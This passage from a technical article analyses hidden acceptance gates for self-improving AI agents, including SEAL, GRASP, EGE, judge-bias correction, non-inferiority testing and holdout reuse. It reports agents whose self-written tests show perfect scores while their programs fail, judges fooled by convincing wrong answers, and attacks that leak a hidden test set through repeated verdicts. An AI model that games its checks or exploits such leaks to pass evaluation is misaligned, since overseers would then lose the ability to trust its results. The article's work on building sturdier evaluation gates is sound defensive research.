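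They also prove a limit on gates that use only evidence the agent can see. If α is the probability of rejecting a sound candidate and β is the probability of accepting one that has got worse, then α + β ≥ 1 − TV. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of the evidence differs between these two cases. It is the largest difference in the probability of any one event between them.

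The gate accepts a sound candidate with probability 1 − α and a worse one with probability β. Because acceptance depends on the evidence, the difference between these probabilities, 1 − α − β, cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV).

Suppose an agent's own tests pass for 99% of sound candidates and 97% of worse ones, and the gate uses only those results. TV is then 0.02, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.98, however the gate uses the results. Accepting every candidate that passes gives α = 0.01 (sound candidates rejected) and β = 0.97 (worse candidates accepted). Rejecting everything reduces β to 0 but raises α to 1. An agent's own tests may be more informative than in this example, and hidden cases help only if sound and worse candidates score differently on them.

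### What SEAL achieved on Atari games

Guo and colleagues tested SEAL on programs that play Atari video games. Each run started with a weak program and lasted ten rounds, in which a language model revised the program and its tests. A separate evaluation then scored the final program over 30 episodes. In these episodes, the game behaved slightly differently than it had during the rounds, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous action.

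Without a gate, the agents' own tests were almost no guide to how well their programs played. Across seven models and five games, the final program always scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but in 15 of the 35 combinations it played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's programs averaged 1.00 on their own tests in every game, including Pong, which they lost by the maximum 21 points.

The fullest comparison of acceptance rules was on Breakout. The table gives the final program's mean score over three random seeds, plus or minus half the difference between the best and worst runs. Random play scores 1.7, and the human reference score is 30.5.

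| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | SEAL | SEAL with audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
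| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL had the higher mean for all six models and roughly doubled GPT-5.5's score. But each cell had only three runs, and the ranges were wide. Doubao's highest and lowest runs under SEAL were 52 points apart.

Two other rules were meant to make the agent's own tests more demanding. One let the agent strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and the other required the program to beat a trivial baseline. Stricter tests can still cover the wrong situations, and under each rule four of the six models had lower means than with no gate.

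It is less clear how much of SEAL's benefit comes from the hidden cases. A gate that uses the agent's own tests can also keep the old program, and that alone may prevent much of the damage. In a smaller pilot with four models, Guo and colleagues gave every condition the same number of candidates. The average final score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with the agent's own tests as the gate, and 15.4 with SEAL. Being able to refuse a change seems to account for about four-fifths of the gain. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the self-test gate did not help GPT-5.5, although it raised the same model's score from 7.5 to 19.9 in the pilot.

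The hidden audit was also sometimes wrong. In one longer run with DeepSeek, SEAL accepted two early programs and rejected the next 19. The second accepted program scored higher than the first on the audit (14.2 against 12.7) but lower in the separate evaluation (13.8 against 17.6), so SEAL kept the worse program for the rest of the run.

On three other games, SEAL raised the final score in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two and lowered it in one. Some gains were large, such as DeepSeek's rise from 204 to 1,092 on Ms. Pac-Man, but GPT-5.5's rise from 779 to 801 on that game was much smaller than the spread between runs. A gate can protect a good program only after the agent has found one, and on Pong, where both ties occurred, DeepSeek and MiniMax lost by the full 21 points with or without SEAL.

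All of these tasks are games that can be scored exactly and repeated easily. Neither is true of a support assistant's work, so the results show that the mechanism can work but are weak evidence of how much it would help in customer service.

### Why the gate returns one bit

The last column of the Breakout table covers runs that used the same audit as SEAL but told the agent the audit scores after a rejection. Doubao's mean fell from 35.1 to 12.7 and GPT-5.5's from 15.2 to 8.3. DeepSeek's did not change, and Gemini's fell by only 2 points. No model's mean rose when the scores were revealed, which supports keeping them secret. However, Doubao's runs varied so much that a single lucky game-player could account for much of its drop, which was the largest.

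When the gate reports only pass or fail, the developers of a support assistant whose prompt fails do not learn whether it mishandled refunds or upset vulnerable customers, and they may waste days fixing the wrong thing. They can look for the fault in development cases and shadow runs, which they are free to inspect. The gate holder can also keep the detailed results sealed until the hidden set is retired, then release them. Withholding the scores slows the leak of information about the hidden set but does not stop it, because each pass-or-fail verdict still reveals a little.

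### Does the verdict itself help?

A gate uses a lot of computation, and an optimiser given extra computation might improve even without a gate. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of accepting or rejecting edits from the effect of the extra computation. Its system writes skills for agents that work with electronic health records, and tests each proposed edit on 36 cases, up to half of which the agent had previously failed and up to half of which it had passed. These cases come from the development data, so the gate is not hidden.

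GRASP first reruns the current skills on all 36 cases to get a fresh baseline. It accepts an edit only if

(F(c) − F₀) − (R(c) − R₀) > 0 and R(c) ≤ R₀.

F counts previously failed cases that now pass, and R counts previously passed cases that now fail. The symbol c marks the edited skills, and the subscript 0 marks the current ones. The edit must fix more cases than it breaks, and the number of broken cases must not rise. Because the rule compares totals, an edit can break one case if it repairs another that the current skills had broken.

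On MedAgentBench, a test of tasks on a health-records server, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 40.6% with no skills and 88.8% with GRASP. Removing the gate and applying every edit reduced the score to 63.5% with four proposals per round and to 40.1% with one, which was no better than having no skills.

Moll and colleagues then ran all the tests but ignored the results. Choosing edits by the model's own preference gave a score of 70.8%, and choosing at random gave 67.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from acting on the test results. Dropping only the limit on broken cases lowered the score by 7 points. These comparisons used three seeds, and scores varied by up to 14 points between seeds.

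The same gate was less useful when Moll and colleagues added it to five other self-improvement methods. All five gained between 1.6 and 15.0 points on familiar kinds of task, but none improved on kinds that were absent from development. A gate can select only for what its cases cover, which is another reason to include more than a sample of the development tasks in the hidden set.

### Candidates with known answers

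One way to check a gate is to submit candidates whose correct verdict is already known. Giampieri put 29 of them through Cortex: 20 placebos (sensible advice irrelevant to the tasks), 5 harmful instructions and 4 good ones. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, working in a small repository built for the study.

Cortex kept two of the good instructions and none of the harmful ones or placebos. The details are less reassuring than these totals, which would fit a cautious gate that works.

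Some of the instructions were rules, which load automatically when the agent opens a matching file. Others were skills, where the agent sees a short description and decides whether to open the rest. The agent never opened 24 of the 29 candidates, including every placebo, yet 10 of those 24 appeared to improve at least one task, nearly always by a single extra pass. The unread text cannot have caused these gains. Cortex rejected these candidates only because it also requires evidence that the agent used the new text.

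Other gates could use the same check. If an optimiser adds an instruction about refunds to the support assistant's prompt, the gate holder can count how many hidden cases involve a refund. If none do, any gain on the hidden set would be due to luck or a side effect of the instruction.

The harmful instructions were barely tested. Two were skills that the agent never opened, as were the two good instructions that Cortex lost. The other three harmful instructions loaded, but Cortex's first round of tests uses tasks that the agent is already failing, so results had almost no room to get worse. One harmful rule broke a task that had passed without it, but Cortex gave no verdict because no task in that round could have shown an improvement. Giampieri accepts that the test did not show whether the gate catches harm.

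The tool as a whole did better than this test suggests. On 23 unseen tasks that played no part in any decision, the instructions that Cortex kept raised the average pass rate over four runs from 21.5% to 76.5%. The gate itself was not hidden, because its tasks came from the sessions that inspired the instructions, as in GRASP.

### A separate exam

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) compared development results with results on a hidden exam. It tested 12 agents for healthcare and finance, made by combining three language models with either weak or thorough instructions and controls. Each agent faced 25 turns of difficult conversation in a development pack and received a readiness score out of 100. It then faced 10 turns with different traps in an exam pack, which it either passed or failed.

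The development pack blocked all six agents with weak instructions, and all six failed the exam. Of the six it let through, two also failed the exam. Both used the weakest model, and one had a readiness score of 80.00, the same as an agent that passed. For those two agents, the development score alone would have led to the wrong decision.

Bousetouane reports an AUC of 0.98 for the readiness score, meaning that a randomly chosen failing agent would almost always score lower than a randomly chosen passing one. The paper attributes this to combining four measures (behaviour, instructions, compliance and governance), but its figures do not support that, because behaviour alone separated the two groups perfectly. Every failing agent scored 52.04 or less on behaviour, and every passing agent scored at least 96. These scores give behaviour an AUC of 1, although the paper lists 0.80.

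The paper also recommends hard blocks, which cap an agent's total score if it has a defect that strengths elsewhere should not offset. This is a sensible way to stop an average from hiding a loss, but the study did not really test it. All six blocked agents already scored below the cap, so the blocks changed none of the totals.

The same software and language models scored both packs, so an agent that fooled the scorer in development could fool it again in the exam. Bousetouane also works for the company that develops the software. Unlike SEAL, the exam compares each agent with a fixed standard instead of the version in service, so an agent could pass and still be worse than that version.

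### What a non-regression rule lets through

SEAL's rule blocks candidates that get clearly worse but does not require them to get better, so a useless edit will usually pass. That may be acceptable while an agent is exploring, since a change with no benefit today can make a later improvement possible. It is harder to justify for a release, because every new version risks faults that the hidden set does not cover.

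Small losses can also add up, because each accepted candidate becomes the incumbent against which the next is compared. If the gate allows the support assistant to lose 2% of its score at each release, ten releases could take it from resolving 80% of requests to about 65% without ever failing the gate. The gate holder can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version.

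An improvement rule, such as Lonkar's requirement of a meaningful gain on a primary metric, would stop both the useless edits and the slow decline. But it would also reject a prompt that works equally well at half the cost, unless cost is a primary metric. *RRSI* (2026), a method for improving agent programs, can still accept a candidate whose gain is too small to distinguish from noise if the candidate is cheaper or changes the program's structure in a new way.

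The reliability of a rule that requires a higher score depends on how well the score is measured. *Scale and Selection* (2026) tested such a rule on robot-control software, accepting a revision only if it beat the current version on the same training cases. With five training cases, the success rate on those cases rose from 20% to 40%, but the final version succeeded in 47% of 100 attempts at unseen tasks, compared with 51% for the original. With 100 training cases, the final version reached 67%.

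## How many test cases a gate needs, and how to correct for a lenient judge

In the earlier comparison on 1,000 hidden cases, the support assistant's new prompt had 70 wins and 40 losses, a gain of 3 percentage points. The gate holder's rule required at least 2. Before calling this a pass, the gate holder has to know how much the gain might have differed on another 1,000 cases.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

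If each win counts as +1, each loss as −1 and each tie as 0, the average is the gain, δ. Its standard error is √((d − δ²)/n), where d is the share of cases on which the two versions disagree and n is the number of cases. Here d is 0.11, so the standard error is 1.04 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 5.0 points.

The new prompt is very probably better than the old one, since the interval excludes zero. But a true gain of 1.5 points would also fit the data, and that is below the minimum useful improvement. A candidate passes if the whole interval lies above that minimum and fails if the whole interval lies below it. This interval includes the minimum, so the result is inconclusive.

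Lonkar keeps the incumbent in the last two cases but logs them separately, because an inconclusive candidate may deserve a larger test and a failed one needs different work. The gate holder can keep that log private and still return a single bit. Adding test cases until the candidate passes is allowed only if the plan provided for it from the start.

When there are few disagreements, an exact test is safer than this approximation. Wang and colleagues use a one-sided McNemar test, which ignores ties and calculates how often a fair coin would produce at least as many wins. At least five wins in eight disagreements would happen by luck 36% of the time, and eight wins 0.4% of the time. If each loss should count as much as λ wins, the coin's probability of a win is set to λ/(1 + λ) instead. At λ = 2, the probability of eight wins in eight disagreements rises to 3.9%.

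The exact test is somewhat too cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that it had considerably less power than the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Five wins and no losses give a two-sided p-value of 0.063 with the exact test and 0.031 with mid-p. The choice of test can therefore decide a verdict, so it belongs in the written rule.

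### Planning the size of the test

Suppose the new prompt truly wins 10% of cases and loses 5%. The versions disagree on 15% of cases, and the gain is 5 points. The gate holder wants a 5% significance level (the chance of declaring a difference when there is none) and 80% power (the chance of detecting a gain of this size). The sample-size formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for comparing two models then reduces to

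n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470.

The gate holder can expect about 47 wins, 24 losses and 400 ties. If each version ran on its own cases, the test would need about 900 cases per version, because differences in case difficulty would no longer cancel out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) likewise found paired designs more efficient in nearly all its comparisons, though the advantage shrank when a judge's scores were added to the human ones.

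The required number grows with the inverse square of the margin to be resolved. All the figures below assume 15% disagreement:

| What the gate must show | True difference | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some gain | +5 points | 470 |
| Some gain | +2 points | 2,900 |
| A gain of at least 2 points | +5 points | 1,300 |
| A loss of no more than 5 points | None | 470 |
| A loss of no more than 1 point | None | 11,800 |

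A published "smallest detectable difference" can be a lead that a test would miss about half the time. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) compared two memory systems on 1,985 questions, and only the 512 on which they disagreed provided evidence of which was better. It gives the smallest detectable lead as 2.2 points with the full set, 5.5 points with 322 questions and 9.4 points with 108. An observed lead of that size would just reach significance, but a true lead of that size would produce a significant result only about half the time. For 80% power, the true lead would have to be about 3.1, 7.8 and 13.5 points respectively.

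These formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Several requests from one customer, or several questions about one document, carry less information than the same number of unrelated cases. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, which is equivalent to losing almost nine-tenths of the cases.

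Running each case several times reduces a different kind of noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repeats would add little, because they can't correct for an unlucky choice of questions. Tools such as *evalci* (2026) do these calculations, so a gate holder has little reason to skip them.

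### Showing that nothing important got worse

A test that finds no significant loss may have been too small to detect one. To show that a protected capability survived, the gate holder needs a non-inferiority test, a method from drug trials. The candidate passes only if the largest loss within the confidence interval is smaller than the permitted loss. SEAL's rule compares scores without allowing for uncertainty, so a candidate whose true loss equals the permitted loss would pass about half the time.

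In the earlier example, the hidden set had 50 cases of vulnerable customers, and the candidate's success on them fell from 90% to 50%. Fifty cases are enough to catch a loss that large but far too few to enforce a limit of 1 point, since at 15% disagreement the interval extends almost 11 points either side of the estimate. The gate holder can collect thousands more cases, accept a wider margin, or state that the check catches only large failures.

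A wider margin reduces the number of test cases needed, but it also allows a larger loss. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes two principles drug regulators use to set the margin. The new treatment should keep a good part of the old one's benefit, typically at least half, and any loss should be small enough to be clinically acceptable. The narrower of the two resulting margins applies. If the current prompt raised safe handling of vulnerable customers from 60% to 90%, keeping half the benefit would allow a 15-point loss. Few organisations would accept that, so the margin should be the smaller loss they would accept.

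A worse version can also pass a non-inferiority test because the test cases are too easy. If both versions get every hidden case right, the measured difference is zero and the interval is very narrow, so the new version passes a test for "no material loss" even though it would fail a test for improvement. Such a test lacks the ability to detect a real difference, which *Through the looking glass*, a guide to these trials, calls assay sensitivity. The guide notes that European regulators recommend adding a placebo group where possible. The equivalent for a gate is to submit a deliberately damaged version and confirm that it fails.

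Mixing the two groups has a similar effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients end up on the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A gate has the same weakness if some of the candidate's replies come from a cache that the incumbent filled.

### When the judge favours the candidate

So far, we have assumed that every win and loss is correct. If a language model decides them, the effect of its mistakes on the comparison depends on whether it makes the same mistakes about both versions.

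Suppose the judge rejects 5% of correct replies and accepts 30% of wrong ones. If these rates are the same for both prompts, the measured difference between them is 65% of the true difference (1 − 0.05 − 0.30), with the same sign. Now suppose that both prompts truly resolve 80% of requests, but the new one writes more convincing wrong answers and the judge accepts 60% of them. The judge then passes 82% of the old prompt's replies and 88% of the new one's. The 6-point gain comes entirely from the judge's errors, and a larger hidden set would only make it look more certain.

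A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, estimates the true accuracy as (p − f)/(1 − m − f), where p is the judge's pass rate, f the share of wrong answers it accepts and m the share of correct answers it rejects. Measuring f and m takes a calibration sample that people or another trusted procedure have also scored. Measuring them once on the incumbent and reusing them for each candidate would save work, but in this example it makes the error larger. The corrected score for the new prompt is (0.88 − 0.30)/0.65 = 89%, so the imaginary gain grows from 6 points to 9.

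Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this problem on real systems. Three judges compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 software issues, and Li checked their verdicts by running the projects' tests. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, the judge's scores alone indicated an improvement that the test results did not establish. Reusing the older version's calibration raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Software tests are also an imperfect standard, and the patches had not yet had independent human review.

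*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same danger with exam questions. On biology questions, one judge was barely better than chance at telling one model's right answers from its wrong ones, but did much better with another model's answers. Applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result with the wrong sign.

The calibration sample therefore has to include the candidate's own replies. The sample also adds uncertainty, which *Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for in its test for a single model by making the test harder to pass when the sample is smaller.

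### EGE's adjusted lower bound

Lonkar's framework, Evidence-Governed Evolution (EGE), applies the same idea to an open-ended series of candidates. It measures gains on primary metrics against the incumbent, and losses on protected capabilities against a fixed reference version. It checks permissions and resource limits separately, and no score can offset a failure on either.

For each metric, EGE draws two fresh samples, one of n test cases and one of m calibration cases. The gate's judge scores both versions on the test cases, and d̄ is the candidate's average lead. On the calibration cases, the judge and a trusted reference procedure, such as a panel of human reviewers, each score both versions, and w̄ is the average amount by which the judge overstates the candidate's lead relative to the reference procedure. The best estimate of the real gain is d̄ − w̄.

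To allow for chance, Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent values lie in a range of width w, the probability that their average misses the true mean by u or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2nu²/w²). Leads run from −1 to 1, a width of 2. Setting the probability equal to e and solving for u gives √(2 ln(1/e)/n). Flattery runs from −2 to 2, because the judge can record a win where the reference procedure records a loss. With probability c, the same steps give √(8 ln(1/c)/m). The adjusted lower bound is

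L = d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − w̄ − √(8 ln(1/c)/m).

The probability that L exceeds the real gain is at most e + c. A primary metric passes if L reaches the minimum improvement, and a protected capability passes if L is at least minus the permitted loss. For the prompt with the imaginary 6-point gain, d̄ and w̄ would both be near 0.06, so L would almost certainly fall below zero.

An optimiser can submit candidates indefinitely, and a fixed 5% risk on each would eventually let a bad one through. EGE instead spreads a total risk α over all of them. For candidate number j and R metric tests,

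e = c = 3α/(π²j²R).

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the test bounds use α/2 in total, however many candidates arrive. The calibration bounds use the other α/2. The probability that EGE ever accepts a candidate that breaks the rule is therefore at most α. This holds even if the optimiser learns from each verdict, provided that every candidate is frozen before its fresh cases are drawn. The count j never restarts, even after a rejection or a rollback.

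### Why EGE needs so many cases

Let g be the spare effect, the amount by which the candidate's true gain exceeds the minimum. If the rule asks for 2 points and the candidate is truly 12 points better, g is 0.10. Lonkar's planning rule counts each of the two square-root terms twice, once because L subtracts it and once because the sample average may itself be unlucky by that much. A share λ of the spare effect covers the test sample and the rest covers the calibration sample:

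n ≥ 8 ln(1/e)/(λ²g²) and m ≥ 32 ln(1/c)/((1 − λ)²g²).

With α = 0.05, R = 2, g = 0.10 and λ = 0.5, each metric needs:

| Candidate | e and c | Test cases | Calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0076 | 15,600 | 62,500 |
| Tenth | 0.000076 | 30,400 | 121,400 |

The ordinary paired formula needs about 120 cases to detect a 10-point gain. EGE needs more, partly because its guarantees are stronger. It limits the risk over every candidate and metric at once, and its sample sizes give the first candidate at least a 98% chance of passing each test, compared with 80% under the ordinary formula.

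Much of the remaining sample size is unnecessary because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores. It therefore allows for the two versions disagreeing on every test case, although real versions mostly agree. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Lonkar mentions as a possible replacement, uses the measured spread. If the versions disagree on 15% of cases, the first candidate needs about 4,500 test cases instead of 15,600. If the judge's errors also shift the comparison by one step on 10% of cases, the calibration sample falls from 62,500 to about 5,100. A normal approximation would reduce the test sample to about 1,400, but would no longer guarantee the error rate.

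EGE's formulas suggest that a gate would need fewer reference scores without the judge. The calibration sample requires the reference procedure to score both versions on 62,500 cases. If that procedure scored the test cases directly, there would be no flattery to correct, and Hoeffding's inequality would require only about 3,900 cases. Changing λ does not make the judge worthwhile, because m never falls below 15,600. Under a variance-based bound, the judge can save labels, but only if its errors are very rare. Li also found little benefit, as adding the judge's scores to an evaluation with 80 labelled tasks narrowed the confidence interval by just 5%. A gate holder who can get trusted scores for a few thousand cases should probably use them and leave the judge out.

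Conservative bounds can also lead a gate to accept few or no updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* tested several gates inside real optimisation loops, with 200 validation cases and 30 rounds per run. One gate used a Bernstein bound and another a Hoeffding bound, and both limited the risk of any false acceptance over the whole run. Across 30 runs each, the Bernstein gate accepted nothing and the Hoeffding gate accepted three updates. With 200 cases, the part of the empirical Bernstein bound that does not depend on spread would alone subtract about 13 points at EGE's first-candidate error level.

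A greedy gate, which kept any update that scored higher, finished 23.6 points above the starting version, even though on average about 46% of the updates it accepted were no improvement. The paper's own method, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. It finished 24.8 points up, and only 2.8% of its accepted updates failed to improve the agent. But its settings allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to be worse by 10 points or more. That limit is too loose for a release to customers, though it may be tolerable inside a search, where later rounds can repair the damage.

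### What the simulation tested

Lonkar tested EGE in simulated campaigns of ten candidates, with 3,000 campaigns for each combination of sample size and judge bias. Each candidate was equally likely to be good (a true gain of 0.25) or harmful (a true loss of 0.10), and the rule required a gain of at least 0.05. The judge added a fixed bias in the candidate's favour.

With a bias of 0.25, a harmful candidate appeared to gain 0.15. The gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidate by chance, so this gate failed in practically every campaign that contained one. The gate with calibration accepted none. With a bias of 0.10 or less, the gate without calibration also accepted none, because the bias was too small to lift a harmful candidate over the minimum.

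The corrected gate missed many good candidates when the samples were smaller. With 5,000 test and 5,000 calibration cases per metric, it accepted 52.6% of them with no bias, 76.2% with a bias of 0.10 and 65.7% with a bias of 0.25. Lonkar does not explain why the rate rises and then falls. The stated settings imply a rate of roughly two-thirds at every level of bias, so the individual figures warrant some caution. With 20,000 cases in each sample, the gate accepted every good candidate.

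Another run was designed to break one of EGE's assumptions. The judge's bias was 0.25 on the test cases but only 0.05 on the calibration cases, as might happen if the calibration cases came from an easier kind of request. The corrected gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 cases in each sample.

Lonkar ran a simulation and did not test a real agent. The simulation confirms that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold, but we don't know how often they would hold for a support assistant. The guarantee is also relative to the reference procedure, so if the human reviewers share the judge's bias toward confident answers, w̄ will be close to zero and the correction will do almost nothing.

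### Small losses over many releases

Even when a gate measures every loss perfectly, the losses it permits can add up over successive releases. Medical statisticians call this biocreep (for example, Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends tying the margin at least partly to the original drug's placebo-controlled trials.

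EGE's fixed reference version serves a similar purpose. With a 2-point margin, the total loss on a protected capability stays within 2 points no matter how many releases follow, as long as the bounds hold.

A reference eventually becomes obsolete, and replacing it quietly would start the drift again. EGE therefore requires a bridge test, which compares the proposed reference with the old one on fresh cases and draws on the same risk budget as the candidates. If ρ₀, ρ₁ and so on are the losses permitted at each of K replacements, and ε is the current margin for candidates, then the version in service can be worse than the original reference by at most

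ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ_(K−1).

With a 2-point margin and four replacements at 1 point each, the limit is 6 points. The terms can be added only if every comparison uses the same metric and the same mix of requests. If the assistant's customers start asking about a new product, the gate holder also has to run the original version on the new requests, which is possible only if someone has kept that version in working order.

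## How repeated use and leaks wear out a hidden test set

EGE draws fresh cases for every candidate, which at its sample sizes means tens of thousands per release. Most gate holders will instead collect one hidden set and reuse it. Each use gives the developers a little information about that set, even if they are only told "accept" or "reject".

### What a one-bit answer gives away

Suppose a variant of the support assistant's prompt passes the gate because of a few lucky cases. The optimiser builds its next candidate on that variant, so the new candidate keeps whatever made the variant do well on those cases. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, because each new candidate depends on the gate's results for earlier ones. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for it, since they are valid only if nobody used the cases to choose the candidate.

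*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions in which a competitor repeatedly submits random answers to the same yes-or-no questions. By chance, about half of the submissions score slightly above 50%. The competitor keeps those and takes a majority vote among them on each question. With 500 hidden questions and 100 submissions, the combined answers would score about 60%, but would still get only 50% on any other questions. The competitor only needs to know which submissions beat 50%, which a pass-or-fail gate could reveal.

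*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds the damage by counting the possible answers. If the developers fixed a candidate before anyone drew the n hidden cases, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that its hidden score exceeds its true score by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²).

Now suppose the gate has already given k verdicts. There are 2^k possible sequences of verdicts, and each sequence leads the optimiser to one particular next candidate (if the optimiser makes random choices, imagine that it made them all in advance). At most 2^k different candidates could therefore come next. The probability that any of them has a hidden score at least ε too high is at most 2^k exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

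ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

For 20 verdicts and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 13.9 + 3.0 = 16.9. With 500 cases, the hidden score could be up to 13 points too high, compared with 5.5 points on a fresh set. With 5,000 cases, the limits are about 4 points and 1.7 points. These limits apply to one version's score, and they double for the candidate's lead over the incumbent because that lead can range from −1 to 1.

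The limit covers every possible strategy, including deliberate attacks, so an ordinary optimiser will usually do much less harm. But it shows why exact scores are more dangerous than verdicts. A score on 500 cases can take 501 values, and ln 501 is about nine times ln 2, so each score counts as much towards the limit as about nine verdicts. Twenty exact scores would raise the possible error from 13 points to 36. In SEAL's experiments, also, no model did better on average when the agent could see the audit scores.

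Fewer sequences are possible if one of the two verdicts is rare. If the gate holder announces in advance that the set will be retired after two acceptances, 20 verdicts can form only 211 sequences instead of about a million, and the limit for 500 cases falls from 13 points to 9. Dwork and colleagues built their remedy on this idea, as did Blum and Hardt.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues wanted an analyst to be able to test many ideas against the same held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles each candidate as follows:

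1. It calculates the candidate's average score on the data the developers can see and on the hidden cases.
2. It checks whether the two averages differ by more than a threshold, such as 4 points, to which it has added some random noise.
3. If they are close, it returns the score on the visible data, so the developers learn only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they are not, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

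The noise comes from differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single record can affect a published result. The optimiser therefore learns almost nothing about individual cases and cannot tailor a prompt to them.

Every answer is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − β, to be within τ of the true score until B candidates have overfitted the visible data. The number of hidden cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a large enough set can support very many queries as long as few candidates overfit.

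In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 visible and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on new data. They selected 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out records. When Thresholdout controlled access to the held-out records, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. In a second experiment, 20 attributes did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

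The proof requires far more data than a prompt gate could have. Its formulas require about 4.5 million hidden cases to answer 20 queries within 5 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and they used less noise in their experiments. Thresholdout also checks only whether the scores on the two sets agree, so a prompt that fools the same judge on both sets would pass.

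### The Ladder

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, ranks entrants on a public leaderboard during a contest and uses separate data for the final result. Blum and Hardt designed a scoring method called the Ladder to keep the public scores accurate. The organiser chooses a margin η, such as 5 points, and scores each submission on the hidden cases. If the submission beats the competitor's previous best by more than η, the organiser announces the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the last announced score.

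With a 5-point margin, the announced score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions arrive. The organiser reveals only when those rises happened and what the new scores were, so the number of possible histories grows slowly with the number of submissions. With a suitable margin, the error in the best announced score after k submissions is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of test examples. If the organiser instead releases nearly exact scores, the majority-vote attack can produce an error on the order of √(k/n).

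The Ladder's guarantee is much tighter than that of simple pass-or-fail verdicts in very long searches, but it is still too loose to certify a 2-point gain. With 5,000 cases and a 5-point margin, the same counting argument limits the Ladder's error to about 21 points after 1,000 submissions and 22 points after 10,000. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the limits are 26 and 83 points.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, obtained a tighter limit by returning only "improved" or "not improved" and closing the test after 50 submissions or seven improvements. With 5,000 cases, the error is at most 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh, and the limits for all seven hold at once.

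Blum and Hardt also proposed a version of the Ladder with no margin to choose, in which a submission must beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them. In a simulated attack with 4,000 hidden labels, Kaggle's usual scores quickly became inflated, while the Ladder's stayed nearly correct. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on predicting photo quality, the rankings barely changed. The replay shows that the Ladder did no harm, but it can't show that it was needed, because little overfitting had occurred in that contest.

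The Ladder's protection weakens if one competitor opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An organisation that runs ten optimisers against one hidden set has the same problem, so the gate holder should keep a single count of the set's uses across all teams.

### Fresh samples, rotation and query budgets

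There are simpler ways to use a hidden set. Suppose the gate holder has 5,000 cases and expects 20 candidates. The table gives the possible overstatement of the last candidate's score, at δ = 0.05:

| Arrangement | Cases per candidate | Possible overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples: 20 sets, one candidate each | 250 | 7.7 points |
| Rotation: 4 sets, five candidates each | 1,250 | 4.8 points |
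| One set, 20 candidates, verdicts only | 5,000 | 4.0 points |
| One set, 20 candidates, exact scores revealed | 5,000 | 12.8 points |

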